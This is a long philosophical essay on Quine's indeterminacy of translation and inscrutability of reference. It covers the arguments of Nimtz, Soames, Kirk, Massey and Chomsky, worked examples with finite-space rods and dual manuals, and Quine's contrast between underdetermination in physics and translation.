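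### Must the object be in the scene?

Nimtz accepts Quine's premise that only verbal behaviour determines what words mean, but argues that Quine's conclusion about reference doesn't follow. He begins by noting that remarks like "It's raining" depend on the speaker's surroundings, while remarks like "Tigers are carnivores" don't. If every word referred to sequences of numbers, he argues, no remark would be tied to the scene in which someone makes it, yet people do make remarks that are. He also rules out cosmic complements, because the complement of a cat is never in the same scene as the cat.

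Nimtz narrows the choice further. A hiker who shouts "A tiger!" and runs is reacting to the region of the scene that the tiger takes up, so a proxy for the tiger would have to be in that region too. This excludes the tiger's shadow but not its surface or its centre of gravity. Nimtz adds that a word like "tiger" should apply to things of one kind, not to a nose on one occasion and a whisker on another, and that those things should stand in the right causal relations to what people say. He concludes that only rather exceptional proxy functions could meet all these conditions, and he tentatively concludes that there are facts about reference after all.

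Quine has an answer to the first step. Once the rules apply in every situation, people on the number reading still say "It's raining" when it rains and stop when it stops. Their behaviour is the same, and the only change is whether the objects they refer to are out in the rain. To exclude numbers, Nimtz must also assume that a word used about a scene refers to something in it. The assumption is natural, but it is about reference, and Quine would ask what behaviour supports it. Davidson, who also used proxy functions to argue that reference is indeterminate, is in a weaker position here. He located the stimulus in the rabbit, which gave the rabbit a role in fixing what "Gavagai" means, so he can't so easily treat its presence as irrelevant to what the word denotes.

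Scott Soames rejects Quine's premise instead. In *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference* (1999), he maintains that reference depends not only on behaviour but also on how people introduced a word in the past and how today's speakers are related to them. This seems right for many words. Two villages might behave alike today even though their ancestors gave the same name to different people. History helps less with "gavagai", because the first speaker to point at a rabbit and name it was also pointing at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage. Someone who appeals to history therefore still has to explain why that speaker named the whole animal.

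### Why Quine called the thesis trivial

Nimtz thinks the indeterminacy of reference would be a disaster. If nothing fixed what words refer to, a remark about the dancer Gene Kelly would be just as much about Mount Everest. People think the same things they say, so nobody could speak or think about one thing rather than another.

Quine saw no disaster, because he thought language connects to the world through whole sentences. In his view, people learn short sentences first, and observation confirms or refutes sentences. Objects serve only to connect one sentence with another. For example, "A cat ate a bad fish and later avoided fish" requires the same cat at both times, but any proxy for the cat makes that connection equally well. Someone who thinks a sentence connects to the world through what its words refer to has much more reason to share Nimtz's alarm.

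For Quine, a word refers to something only relative to a translation manual. To say that "gavagai" denotes rabbits is to choose a manual that translates it as "rabbit". He took his own language at face value, which raises further problems. Soames objects that Quine's account can't be what people ordinarily mean by "refers". If someone says that Maria's word refers to rabbits, the claim could have been true even if the person making it had never existed or never spoken a language. Soames allows that this might not persuade a sceptic like Quine, who may see little difference between explaining the ordinary notion of reference and replacing it.

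Quine called the thesis trivial because it requires only that odd interpretations of the words in a sentence can cancel out, leaving the translation of the sentence unchanged. This happens when "Tabitha sleeps" is reinterpreted using complements. "Gavagai" is an extreme case because the word is the whole sentence, so there are no other words to adjust.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Quine was disappointed with the debates over the rabbit example and offered critics a separate argument, the "argument from above", which doesn't begin with individual words. Proxy functions can't provide an example of his main thesis, holophrastic indeterminacy, because they leave every sentence true in the same situations as before. And even if Evans or Nimtz is right that "gavagai" refers to rabbits, two manuals could agree on that word and still conflict over what the villagers say about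 their ancestors.

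## Can two good manuals disagree about whole sentences?

Quine (1970) made his separate argument for the holophrastic thesis in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. The paper begins with physics before turning to translation.

### The argument from above

A physical theory goes beyond the evidence collected so far, since a future observation may contradict it. It also goes beyond everything anyone will ever observe, since the event that would refute it may happen with nobody watching. An observation sentence, such as "It's raining", is true or false once we attach a date and place to it, whether or not anyone was there to look. Quine made the stronger claim that two physical theories could contradict each other and yet both be compatible with all the truths formed this way, for every date and place. Such theories are empirically equivalent.

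His argument then runs as follows.

1. A and B are physical theories that contradict each other but fit all possible observations.
2. A linguist who translates a foreign physicist starts by matching his observation sentences with her own.
3. To translate his theoretical sentences, she needs analytical hypotheses. Their ultimate justification is only that his theory and her translation of it imply matching observation sentences.
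4. A and B fit the same observations, so a translation on which he believes A can pass this test, and so can one on which he believes B.
5. The linguist can therefore accept A herself and still translate him as believing either theory.

She can't settle the matter with new data, because both theories fit any data she could show him. Asking him about his theory won't settle it either, because he will answer in his own language and she can translate his answers to fit either theory.

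Quine didn't claim that both readings are always available. One may need much longer paraphrases, in which case he allowed simplicity to guide the choice. If both need hopelessly roundabout rules, the linguist might conclude that the physicist holds a false theory, an obscure one, or no coherent theory at all. But each reading might be only moderately roundabout, at different points. The linguist's choice would then depend on which manual she happened to find first.

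Quine addressed the argument to people who already accept step 1, and he let them decide how far it goes. Someone who thinks observation leaves only the most speculative physics open has to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine himself thought observation leaves even ordinary traits of ordinary bodies open. He called this argument pressing from above. Pressing from below would mean starting with the indeterminacy of reference and looking for long sentences about "gavagai" that differ materially between the rabbit and rabbit-part readings. He found it plausible that such sentences exist but didn't offer this as a proof.

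### Two theories of space

Step 1 requires two theories that really conflict, and some pairs only seem to. In Riemann's geometry, all straight lines meet, even on the surface of a sphere, while in Euclid's, a sphere's surface has no straight lines. The conflict disappears if we read Riemann's "straight line" as "great circle", a circle like the equator. Quine regarded this as a difference in word choice.

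He thought the difference between Poincaré's infinite space and his finite sphere of shrinking bodies went deeper. Suppose the sphere has a radius R of 1,000 metres, and a rod one metre long at the centre is 1 − (r/R)² metres long at a distance r from the centre. If someone lays such rods end to end from the centre outwards, they need about R × artanh(r/R) of them to reach distance r, and this number grows without limit as r approaches R.

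| Distance from the centre in the finite theory | Length of a rod there | Rods needed to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.75 m | 549 |
| 900 m | 0.19 m | 1,472 |
| 990 m | 0.02 m | 2,647 |
| 999 m | 0.002 m | 3,800 |

Nobody ever reaches the edge. Someone who believes that rods keep their length will read the last column as metres and conclude that space is infinite. If light bends to match, no observation will show that either party is wrong.

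Suppose a foreign physicist counts 1,472 rods from the village well to a tower, then says two sentences about the measurement. Manual M1 translates them as "The tower is 1,472 metres away" and "A rod keeps its length when you carry it". Manual M2 translates them as "The tower is 900 metres away" and "A rod shrinks as you carry it towards the tower". Either pair explains his count. But if the tower were 1,472 metres away and the rods shrank, he would have needed more than 1,472 of them, so we can't mix translations from the two manuals.

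The philosopher Edwin Levy published an example of this general kind in 1971, based on measurement in deviant geometries. Quine called it artificial but plausible, and thought that in light of it one could "scarcely question" the holophrastic thesis.

That seems too confident. Translating two sentences is easy, but the manuals also have to cover everything else the physicist says. The finite theory gives space a centre and, as Quine pointed out, the infinite theory has no corresponding term. Suppose the physicist has a phrase that M2 translates as "the centre of space" and M1 might translate as "the place we measure from". Suppose he then remarks that no measurement could ever show whether the centre is under the well. A believer in the finite theory would say that, but it would be absurd to say it of a place that people have chosen to measure from. If he has no such phrase, M2 has to add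 a centre to remarks that don't mention one.

Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, points out that people also use the words of geometry outside physics, when they discuss cloth and huts. A rival translation has to work there too, and he doesn't think it's obvious that one could.

### Numbers, planes and denials

The philosopher Gilbert Harman took an example from arithmetic. Mathematicians can treat the whole numbers as sets in more than one way. In both schemes below, 0 is the empty set.

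- **John von Neumann's scheme.** Each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}.
- **Ernst Zermelo's scheme.** Each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the number before it, so 5 is {4}.

A translator can use either scheme to turn all of ordinary arithmetic into set theory without changing any sentence's truth value. But "3 ∈ 5", which means that 3 is a member of 5, is true in von Neumann's scheme and false in Zermelo's. No proxy function could produce this result, because it would reinterpret "∈" along with the numerals, while here "∈" keeps its meaning.

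However, as Quine noted and Harman recognised, "3 ∈ 5" is nonsense until someone has identified numbers with sets. The two translations conflict over a sentence that arithmetic doesn't need and that people don't say when they count. A mathematician who did need it would give the linguist a reason to prefer one scheme.

Another example, associated with the logician Gottlob Frege, comes from a branch of geometry in which the axioms all stay true if one exchanges the words "point" and "plane" throughout. "Three points that are not on one line lie in exactly one plane" becomes "Three planes that do not share a line meet in exactly one point". Bostrom accepts the philosopher Robert Kirk's reply that the exchange works only because the axioms leave both words uninterpreted. A speaker who uses one of the words while looking at a dot gives the linguist evidence that isn't in the axioms.

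Gerald Massey's dual manual of 1978 conflicts with the standard manual over every sentence. It translates each simple sentence as the negation of its standard translation, "and" as "or", and "all" as "some". It also treats the villagers as denying whatever they volunteer.

| | Ordinary manual | Dual manual |
|---|---|---|
| First part | "It is raining" | "It is not raining" |
| Joining word | "and" | "or" |
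| Second part | "The goats are out" | "The goats are not out" |
| What the villager does with the whole sentence | asserts it | denies it |

Denying "It is not raining or the goats are not out" means rejecting both halves, so on the dual manual the villager still believes that it is raining and that the goats are out. The same is true of longer sentences, because the denial always undoes the reversal.

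Quine objected that treating volunteered sentences as denials is "a gratuitous reversal" of the usual approach. Bostrom compares the manual to a theory that says dropped objects fall upwards, with a note explaining that "upwards" means downwards. Hitchcock's *Massey and Kirk on the Indeterminacy of Translation* (1992) defends Massey's manuals against further objections from Kirk.

Quine's objection that the reversal is gratuitous is hard to reconcile with his own views. By his later standard, a manual is good if conversation and negotiation go well with it, and someone who had mastered the dual manual would get on just as well with the villagers. The reversal makes the manual inconvenient, but Quine usually held that inconvenience doesn't settle questions of fact. A better objection is that both manuals attribute the same beliefs to the villager. Their translations of his sentence contradict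 each other, but they also differ on what he is doing with the sentence, and the two differences cancel out.

Massey's Cretan manual doesn't cancel the contradiction in this way. Under this manual, the villagers assert the dual translations, so they are lying whenever they are telling the truth under the ordinary one. Bostrom replies that it is psychologically implausible that a whole community lies to one another all the time.

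### Kirk's dilemma

Without a convincing example, the thesis depends on the general argument, which Kirk attacked in 1973 and 1977. One can put his objection as a dilemma about step 3. If Quine assumes that nothing beyond matching observation sentences could make one translation of a theory correct, he has assumed most of what he set out to prove. If he doesn't assume it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might fix the translation even though observation doesn't fix the physics.

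A linguist can translate a sentence without having any idea how to find out whether it is true. In Newton's physics, for example, no experiment can reveal whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting steadily in one direction, since everything in it would behave the same either way. Suppose a foreign physicist says that the whole universe is drifting, and uses the same word for "drifting" that his neighbours use when they talk about boats. The linguist learned that word by watching boats, so she can translate his claim.

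A defender of Quine could still translate the word as "drifting" for boats and as "standing still" for the universe as a whole, and adjust the translations of a few related sentences. This manual would be consistent with all of the physicist's answers, but it makes an exception for the universe that those answers give no reason to add.

Allen (2010) writes in *Can Theoretical Underdetermination support the Indeterminacy of Translation?* that even Quine accepted that Kirk's own counterexample worked. The best reply on Quine's behalf is that step 3 need not be a bare assumption, because he argued separately, from how children learn language, that there is no more to meaning than public behaviour. If that is right, the argument from above doesn't have to prove indeterminacy by itself, only to show where behaviour is likely to leave translation open. Talk about things nobody can observe is a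 reasonable place to look.

This reply answers the charge of circularity, but the argument still has a gap. A physicist's behaviour includes the inferences he draws as well as his descriptions of what he observes. Bostrom points out that A and B may have different structures, and that a theory's structure may show in how its believers state it, as in the example of the centre of space. He adds that there may be psychological grounds for thinking that a speaker has one theory in mind and not the other. A strict verificationist, who holds that a claim is meaningless if no observation could bear on it, would conclude that A and B aren't both fully meaningful.

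If A and B do share a structure, they may not differ in meaning. Jonathan Bennett, whose argument Bostrom quotes, reasoned that two English sentences can both be secure translations of one foreign sentence only if every fact about the first has a counterpart in a fact about the second. He concluded that the two sentences would then mean the same by any reasonable standard. Two complete manuals would also give us a rule for turning A into B, since we could pair their translations of each foreign sentence. In the geometry of the sphere, Quine took such a rule to show that the difference was only verbal.

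Bennett's conclusion is too strong. Quine's later wording of the thesis requires only that the two manuals give translations that can't be swapped in an English conversation. "The tower is 900 metres away" and "The tower is 1,472 metres away" meet that requirement, because they match only if one also changes what one says about rods. But a critic can fairly say that manuals related in this way disagree less about the physicist's beliefs than their English suggests.

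Most critics think Quine needs theories that are compatible with all possible evidence but incompatible with each other, and they doubt that any exist. Allen argues that he can rely on a weaker, less controversial kind of underdetermination, together with a modest reading of the rabbit example. This makes the first premise easier to accept. But Quine's thesis is about everything speakers are disposed to say, so he would still need a reason to think that the choice between manuals stays open once all those dispositions are taken into account.

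### Kirk's attempt to prove determinacy

Kirk also tried to show that translation is determinate. His argument, as Bostrom reports it, concerns two children, Emma and Marcia. Emma is learning English and Marcia is learning Martian, which is English with every unit of meaning spelt backwards, so that "bird" becomes "drib". The children are alike in every other way. At first each knows about 200 basic expressions and can form only very simple sentences, tied so closely to what is happening around them that no rival manual would fit. Each child then adds new words one at a time, explained in words she already knows. The argument is that if no single step makes a rival manual possible, none is possible at the end either.

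Bostrom finds the mistake in the word "explanation". If the children could define each new word in terms of the old ones, they could replace it with its definition, and translation would stay determinate. But Quine denied that people can define theoretical words in terms of observation. A child who merely hears an explanation of "atom" has to form her own idea of it, and two different ideas might serve equally well. The difference might not matter until the children's languages were rich enough to offer different ways of talking about the same things.

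This also suggests how indeterminacy could exist without anyone noticing it. Only one manual fits a few hundred sentences about things in view. Each new word gives a translator more to adjust, and at some point a second manual might become possible. A linguist with a working manual would have no reason to look for it. Bostrom's picture shows that the thesis is coherent and that Kirk's proof doesn't refute it, but it gives no reason to think that the second manual ever appears.

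### One belief with two truth values

If two conflicting manuals were both correct, it would be hard to say what the speakers believe. Darmstadter (1974) presents this as a puzzle in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*. A villager sincerely assents to a sentence S. One correct manual translates S as A, which is true, and another translates it as B, which is false. If both translations are correct, then believing S seems to be the same as believing A and also the same as believing B. So believing A is the same as believing B, although one belief is true and the other false.

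Quine would not have been troubled, because he doubted that it means anything to ask which of the two the villager really believes. In 1992 he also suggested that two manuals define two different relations, translation₁ and translation₂, which avoids the contradiction. A is a translation₁ of S and B is a translation₂ of S, and the reasoning fails because it treats these as a single relation. The drawback is that nobody can say what the villager believes without first choosing a manual.

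Darmstadter thought that such freedom would not last once enough people spoke both languages. Suppose Ann and Ben have both learned the language of the villagers who left their field unsown. Ann translates one of the villagers' sentences as "The ancestor who owns this field is tired", and Ben translates it as "The soil in this field is exhausted". When Ben accepts the villagers' sentence, Ann expects him to accept the English one about the ancestor, but he doesn't. She will keep misjudging him unless she treats his remarks in the two languages as coming from two people, which would waste much of what she knows about him. Darmstadter expected bilinguals to settle on a common manual for this reason, though he admitted that his arguments made this only somewhat probable. Once they had settled on one, he thought, anyone who used a different manual would misjudge people.

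But he also granted that the bilinguals could settle on either manual, and that neither is the real translation until they do. Their agreement would be like a rule about which side of the road to drive on, which is worth following once everyone has adopted it. Quine could accept this. He allowed that using one manual rather than the other might change how people talk afterwards, and he credited this point to Kirk. But he held that both manuals would still fit how people talked before equally well.

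### How much is open?

Bostrom concluded that nobody had given a good argument for or against the thesis. He also argued that indeterminacy comes in degrees, and he thought the degree is probably not very high.

Quine thought it was impossible to give a real example of holophrastic indeterminacy, because the thesis involves too much of a language at once and nobody is going to carry out a successful radical translation of the same language twice. But *Indícios empíricos de indeterminação da tradução em estudos etnográficos brasileiros* (2025) presents translations from the ethnography of Amerindian peoples as actual cases that meet Quine's criteria. Such cases can show that competent translators disagree about some sentences. Establishing indeterminacy also requires showing that no further question to the speakers could favour either translation, and that the translation of the rest of the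 language can be adjusted to suit either one.

Holophrastic indeterminacy is therefore still a conjecture. If behaviour is all there is to meaning, as Quine held, there is some reason to expect it in the most speculative parts of physics. The case is much weaker for talk about fields, goats and debts, where it depends on his further belief that observation does not settle even the ordinary traits of ordinary things. The rival manuals proposed so far either conflict only over sentences that nobody uses, have differences that cancel out, or need exceptions like the one for a drifting universe.

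## Why would simplicity count in physics but not in translation?

When two physical theories fit the same observations, physicists prefer the simpler one and often think it is more likely to be true. A linguist with two translation manuals that fit the same behaviour will also prefer the simpler one, but Quine held that there is no fact about which manual is correct. His critics accused him of holding linguistics to a stricter standard than physics.

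### What Quine said about simplicity

In *Word and Object*, Quine says that simplicity helps scientists decide which hypotheses to test. *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy* (Martin and Smith, 1974) quotes his remark that simplicity "prompts their adoption for testing", after which scientists test them by observation. Quine also thought that a simpler hypothesis was more probable, meaning that it was more likely to agree with future observations.

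Suppose a linguist has heard forty nouns, and the villagers add "-mi" to each of them when they mean more than one. She could conclude that "-mi" marks the plural of every noun, or of every noun except the names of fish, which she hasn't heard yet. She guesses the first because it is simpler. She can find out whether she was right when she hears a villager talk about several trout.

Her bet makes sense because the two hypotheses predict different remarks. Two manuals that fit everything the villagers are disposed to say predict the same remarks, so the simpler one has no better chance of agreeing with the next observation. But the same is true of two physical theories that fit all possible observations, so simplicity, as Quine described it in 1960, is no more evidence for the simpler theory than for the simpler manual.

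In his 1970 paper, Quine considered using screens and similar devices to show a villager the difference between rabbits and rabbit parts, and so find out which of them "gavagai" denotes. He thought this might at most hint at which translations of "same" and of plural endings would turn out most natural. One could then say either that the other translations had never really been open, or that they had been open and naturalness was only "a practical consideration" for choosing among translations. Quine thought there was no real difference between these two descriptions.

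Quine could dismiss it without weakening his case because the passage was about reference, and his argument about whole sentences relied on two readings of a foreign physicist that were about equally simple. Simplicity can't decide between them, whatever role it has. Someone who thinks that simplicity reveals the facts about meaning therefore also has to show that the best manuals never tie in simplicity.

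When Quine remarked in *Pursuit of Truth* that a needlessly complicated grammar would be bad psychology, he treated simplicity as evidence about the villagers' minds. Later in the book, he gave simplicity a much larger role. He imagined a complete theory of the world that fits all possible observations as well as ours does, but is far clumsier and depends on terms that we can't define using our own. He recommended barring those terms from our language as meaningless, since they don't help us predict anything. Simplicity and naturalness, he wrote, would then be "making the difference between truth and meaninglessness".

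These remarks are hard to reconcile. If clumsiness is enough to exclude a theory of the world that fits every observation, it is not obvious why a translation manual that fits all behaviour should be exempt. A manual on which "Tabitha" denotes everything except the cat is clumsy and predicts nothing that the ordinary manual doesn't.

Quine's best defence is that he called the clumsy theory's special terms meaningless without calling the theory false. Suppose that space has a centre in the clumsy theory. The theory's clumsiness then gives us a reason to stop talking about a centre, but no reason to think that space lacks one. If so, simplicity is close to a convenience in physics too, at least when the rival theories fit all possible observations.

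### The charge of a double standard

Chomsky (1969), in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, objected that a translator is in the same position as any other scientist. Her hypotheses go beyond the evidence, so one can imagine rivals that fit it equally well. The same is true of a physicist's hypotheses, yet Quine did not conclude that there is no fact about the size of space. Chomsky saw no reason why the existence of rivals should mean there are no facts in linguistics if it doesn't mean that in physics.

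The philosopher Colin McGinn puts the objection more bluntly in *Determinacy of Translation*. He finds the idea that other people's word "rabbit" means "undetached rabbit part" no more plausible than the idea that the next electron we observe will have a positive charge. The comparison shows how odd the rival translations would be as guesses, but Quine never offered them as guesses. He held that there is no fact about which translation is correct, so the comparison will persuade only someone who already thinks there is one.

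### Quine's reply

Quine told Chomsky that the indeterminacy of translation is "parallel but additional" to the uncertainty in physics. He claimed that the choice of translation manual would remain open even given "the whole truth about nature". To support this, he adds two steps about physics (5 and 6 below) to his earlier argument about meaning.

1. There is a fact about which of two claims is true only if some physical difference decides between them.
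2. A physical difference bears on what people mean only if it shows up in what they do or are disposed to do.
3. Some conflicting manuals fit everything that the speakers do and are disposed to do.
4. So no physical difference decides between those manuals, and there is no fact about which one is correct.
5. Two physical theories that contradict each other describe different physical states, even if they fit the same observations.
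6. So the world's actual physical states agree with at most one of the two theories, and if one of them is true, there is a fact about which it is.

| What we hold fixed | Is the choice between two physical theories still open? | Is the choice between two manuals still open? |
|---|---|---|
| All observations so far | yes | yes |
| All possible observations | yes | yes |
| All physical facts | no | yes |

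Chomsky's comparison covers the first two rows, and Quine's contrast appears only in the third. So the existence of rival hypotheses was not Quine's only reason for concluding that translation lacks facts.

But the "no" in the third row is trivial, because physics is about physical facts, so those facts settle its questions. Facts about meaning, if there are any, would settle the questions of translation in the same way. The reply therefore depends on whether "the whole truth about nature" already includes facts about meaning.

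Martin and Smith make this objection by imagining that we build up science in stages, from everyday bodies to microscopic ones and later to language. Even if we knew every truth about stones and rabbits, the choice between theories of particles would still be open. This adds to any uncertainty about stones, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about particles. Chemistry, geology and economics each add some uncertainty too. Martin and Smith conclude that Quine can single out linguistics only if he has already excluded it from the theory of nature, and that he then needs a reason for doing so.

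Quine's reason is that two geologists who disagree about what lies under a mountain also disagree, in effect, about where certain particles are. By premises 2 and 3, two linguists with rival manuals need not disagree about where any particle is. This answers the objection only for someone who accepts premise 2. A critic who thinks that meaning depends partly on what happens inside people's heads will say that the linguists disagree about what happens there.

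### A test for facts

Quine later gave a more exact test. Moore follows him in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, calling two accounts physically equivalent if they are compatible with exactly the same distributions of fundamental physical states. By this test, if two physically equivalent accounts conflict, there is no fact about which is right.

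This test is too strict for Quine's own argument. The villagers in the earlier example leave a poor field unsown, either because a tired ancestor owns it (manual M1) or because the soil is exhausted (M2). Both manuals are supposed to fit everything these villagers are disposed to do. But other villagers might make the same sounds and also carry milk to the ancestor's grave and ask him how he slept. M1 would fit them much better than M2. So some arrangements of physical states are compatible with M1 but not with M2. The manuals are therefore not physically equivalent, and by this test there is a fact about which is right.

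One could reply that the imagined villagers speak a different language and don't count. But then only the manuals' fit with the actual villagers matters, which suggests a weaker test, under which there is no fact if the world's actual physical states are compatible with both accounts. Premises 2 and 3 support that much. The contrast with physics also remains, because the actual states are compatible with at most one of two contradictory physical theories.

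Premise 1 has a further difficulty. If "fact" simply means a physical difference, the premise is true by definition, and someone who believes in irreducible truths about meaning can accept it and use another word for those truths. If the premise is a claim about the world, it needs an argument.

Moore reads it as a very broad claim. On his reading, Quine takes physics to be whatever science identifies the fundamental states that change when anything happens. If immaterial souls existed and affected what happens, physicists would have to include them. This makes premise 1 easier to accept, but it also lets a critic say that physicists will have to include meanings too if meanings affect what happens, and Quine then has to show that they have no such effect.

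### Do meanings explain anything?

Martin and Smith think Quine's real complaint was that explaining speech by people's ideas only restates what needed explaining, and that indeterminacy was "something of a red herring". Quine compared such explanations to a joke in Molière, where opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

Quine had a similar worry about a cat that wants to get onto a particular roof. He took the cat's wanting to be a matter of physiology, but thought the bodily states that would count as this desire were too varied for any manageable anatomical description to cover. Martin and Smith suggest that, for Quine, talk of meanings has the same fault, since it divides up people's inner states in ways that probably don't match the mechanisms that produce speech.

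Martin and Smith therefore advise linguists to defend their field by looking for behavioural evidence that the structures they posit are real, rather than by arguing that translation is determinate. Their example is the work of Fodor and the psychologist Thomas Bever on whether the segments into which linguists divide sentences are psychologically real.

This advice turns part of the dispute into a question that experiments could help to answer, but it doesn't explain why Quine treated physics and translation differently. The villagers' behaviour fits both M1 and M2, so the difference between them explains nothing the villagers do. Similarly, the difference between an infinite space and a finite one in which rods shrink explains no observation. If explanatory weakness is the problem with choosing between M1 and M2, it is also a problem with choosing between those two theories of space.

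According to Peterson's *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (1984), critics replied to Quine that linguists already study the facts he denies. Quine's defenders answered that linguistics is itself full of appeals to meanings, and so is as suspect as translation. Hockney's *The bifurcation of scientific theories and indeterminacy of translation* (1975) proposed an account of linguistics that respects Quine's limits on behavioural science and does not use synonymy.

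Peterson thinks the critics should have compared translation with quantum mechanics. On a common interpretation of that theory, an electron with a definite momentum has no definite position, so no fact settles where it is. The comparison would give the critics less than they wanted, because they would have to concede that some questions about meaning have no answer. But it suggests that a subject can contain such questions and still be a science.

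### Two equally good theories of the world

According to step 6, if one of two contradictory physical theories is true, there is a fact about which one is true. Quine was less sure of this in the closing pages of *Pursuit of Truth*. He first removed the contradiction, using a method he had learned from Davidson. Suppose rods keep their length when someone carries them in our theory, but shrink in the rival theory. No observation fixes which use of "length" is right, so we can write "length₁" in our theory and "length₂" in the other, and the theories no longer contradict each other.

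We can exclude a rival theory's special terms if the theory is clumsy. If it is as neat as ours, we no longer have that reason to exclude them, and Quine described two attitudes we might take.

- **Sectarian.** We call our own theory true and the rival's special terms meaningless, because we have no higher access to truth than our own developing theory.
- **Ecumenical.** We call both theories true, because it would be unfair to favour one of two theories that are equally economical and have the same evidence.

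One ecumenical option is to join the two theories. Quine rejected this as uneconomical because it adds terms without adding predictions. Davidson's version keeps the theories separate and calls each of them true in a larger language that contains the terms of both. Quine admitted vacillating between Davidson's version and the sectarian attitude. He also said that a sectarian can change sides, calling each theory true while using it, and he came to see the issue as mostly "a question of words".

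Quine's contrast between physics and translation is hard to defend whether he counts two empirically equivalent theories as both true or only one as true. If both are true, nothing in the world makes one right and the other wrong, which is what he said about rival translation manuals. He even reconciled rival theories and rival manuals in the same way, by treating a shared term as two distinct terms, such as "length" in physics and "translation" in linguistics. If only one theory is true, there is a fact that no possible observation could reveal. Chomsky can then ask why there couldn't be a fact about meaning that no behaviour could reveal.

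Quine's answer is premise 2, which he based on how people learn a language. The premise rules out hidden facts about meaning but not about nature, and it does not depend on any particular view of rival physical theories.

Part of Quine's reply also holds on the ecumenical view. Whichever theory of the world we use, the choice between manuals would still be open, so the indeterminacy of translation would still be additional to the underdetermination of physics. But Quine could no longer claim that there is always a fact in physics where translation has none. He did insist that the rival theories "describe one and the same world", much as calipers and a tape measure give the diameter of the same sphere, but a linguist could likewise say that rival manuals describe the same villagers.

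### Choosing what is true

In his main argument, Moore points out that elegance, simplicity and usefulness guide both physicists and translators. Physicists use them to help find out what the facts are. If translators have no facts to find, they in effect decide what is true when they choose the simplest manual.

Moore doesn't think it absurd to call something true when no fact decides it. It is true that electrons have negative charge and positrons positive charge, although nothing in the world determined which charge should be called negative. Similarly, a linguist who has adopted M1 could call its translations true.

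Quine let simplicity settle some questions about infinite sets that make no difference to any observation. He welcomed a principle that answers several of them because it cuts away the more extravagant parts of set theory, and he compared this to simplifications that scientists count as progress. As Moore reads him, he also held that there are no facts in these remote parts of mathematics, so he let simplicity decide what is true even where there was no fact to discover.

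According to Moore, this commits Quine to the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, which he rejected. Philosophers call a true sentence analytic if its meaning alone makes it true, as with "All bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic if its truth also depends on the facts. Quine denied that anyone could draw a clear line between the two.

Suppose Ann adopts M1 as the correct manual and Ben adopts M2. If there is no fact about which is correct, Ann can't say that Ben is mistaken. She has to say that he means something different by a word such as "correct". Ann also accepts the sentence "Either M1 is correct or M2 isn't". To reject it, she would have to drop M1 and adopt M2. That would change what she means, not what she believes about the world, so the sentence is analytic for her.

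Moore turns this into a general definition, based on every possible way of marking all the sentences of our language as true or false. A true sentence S is analytic if each marking that makes S false has a physically equivalent marking that makes S true. In other words, nobody ever needs to deny S to describe a different physical world.

One of Moore's examples is "All bachelors are less than ten feet tall". If things grew rapidly as they moved away from the centre of the earth, bachelors in aeroplanes could be taller than that. Someone might have to deny the sentence to describe such a universe, and it would then be synthetic. But someone who denies "All bachelors are unmarried" might only be using "bachelor" to mean a man who dislikes women, and could describe the same world without denying the sentence.

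If Moore is right, Quine can't sharply separate the two kinds of uncertainty while denying a sharp line between analytic and synthetic sentences. He would have to accept both distinctions, reject both, or give up something else that led to the conflict. Moore says the philosopher Richard Rorty is keen to reject both.

Quine could also say that both distinctions are matters of degree, and Moore finds some evidence that this tempted him. Simplicity would then reveal a lot about the world in some cases, such as the plural ending "-mi", and very little in others, such as the choice between ancestors and soil. This position seems sensible, but if Quine held it, he could not say flatly that there is no fact about which manual is correct.

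### What all the rivals have in common

Quine made a similar argument about grammars in 1972. A grammar *fits* a speaker if it generates the sentences she accepts. It *guides* her, in his sense, only if she knows its rules and can state them. Many grammars generate the same sentences, so he thought fit gave no grounds for calling any one of them correct.

Chomsky replied in 1986 that scientists routinely accept the hidden structures in their best theories, such as the structure of a benzene molecule. He thought linguists were equally entitled to accept that the rules in their best theory help to cause what people say, whether or not they can state those rules themselves.

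In *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics*, Johnson accepts Quine's claim that there are rival, equivalent grammars. But he argues that the features they all share describe the speaker, and that the rest are features of the notation.

His model is temperature. Suppose it is 10 °C in the morning, 20 °C at noon and 40 °C in a greenhouse.

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 10 | 50 |
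| Noon | 20 | 68 |
| Greenhouse | 40 | 104 |
| Noon divided by morning | 2 | 1.36 |
| Rise from noon to greenhouse, divided by rise from morning to noon | 2 | 2 |

"Noon is twice as hot as the morning" is true only in Celsius, so it depends on the scale and is not a fact about the weather. The second rise is twice the first on both scales, so that ratio is a feature of the temperatures themselves. The ratio stays the same whenever we change scales by multiplying every temperature by a positive number α and then adding a number β, because subtracting two temperatures cancels β and dividing one difference by another cancels α.

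New evidence can change which features count as real. Once scientists establish where absolute zero is and require every scale to put its zero there, β has to be zero, so ratios of temperatures are the same on every scale. Noon is then about 3.5 per cent hotter than the morning.

Similarly, a linguist could divide "the white rabbit" into "the" and "white rabbit", or into "the white" and "rabbit". If no evidence of any kind favours one grouping, Johnson would treat the choice like a choice between scales. But his evidence can include facts about psychology and how children learn, as well as which sentences speakers accept, and these facts might favour one grouping.

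Johnson discusses grammars, but one can apply his idea to manuals and theories too. On both M1 and M2, the villagers think that the field needs a year without crops. On both theories of space, a surveyor needs 1,472 rods to reach the tower. If only the common features are real, there is no fact about whether the villagers are talking about an ancestor or about soil, but there is also no fact about whether space is infinite.

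This removes the double standard by treating physics the way Quine treated translation. Whenever rivals fit all possible evidence, simplicity becomes a convenience in both subjects, just as Celsius may be handier than Fahrenheit. But this view rules out believing, as Quine was prepared to, that reality goes beyond anything people could find out about it.

### If the simplest grammar is a claim about the brain

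Quine's contrast between physics and translation holds if three assumptions are true. The first is that all facts are physical; otherwise, there could be separate facts about meaning. The second is that there is nothing more to meaning than people's dispositions to public behaviour; otherwise, differences inside the brain could decide between translation manuals that fit the same behaviour. The third is that at most one of two rival physical theories is true; otherwise, some questions in physics would lack an answer, just as questions in translation do.

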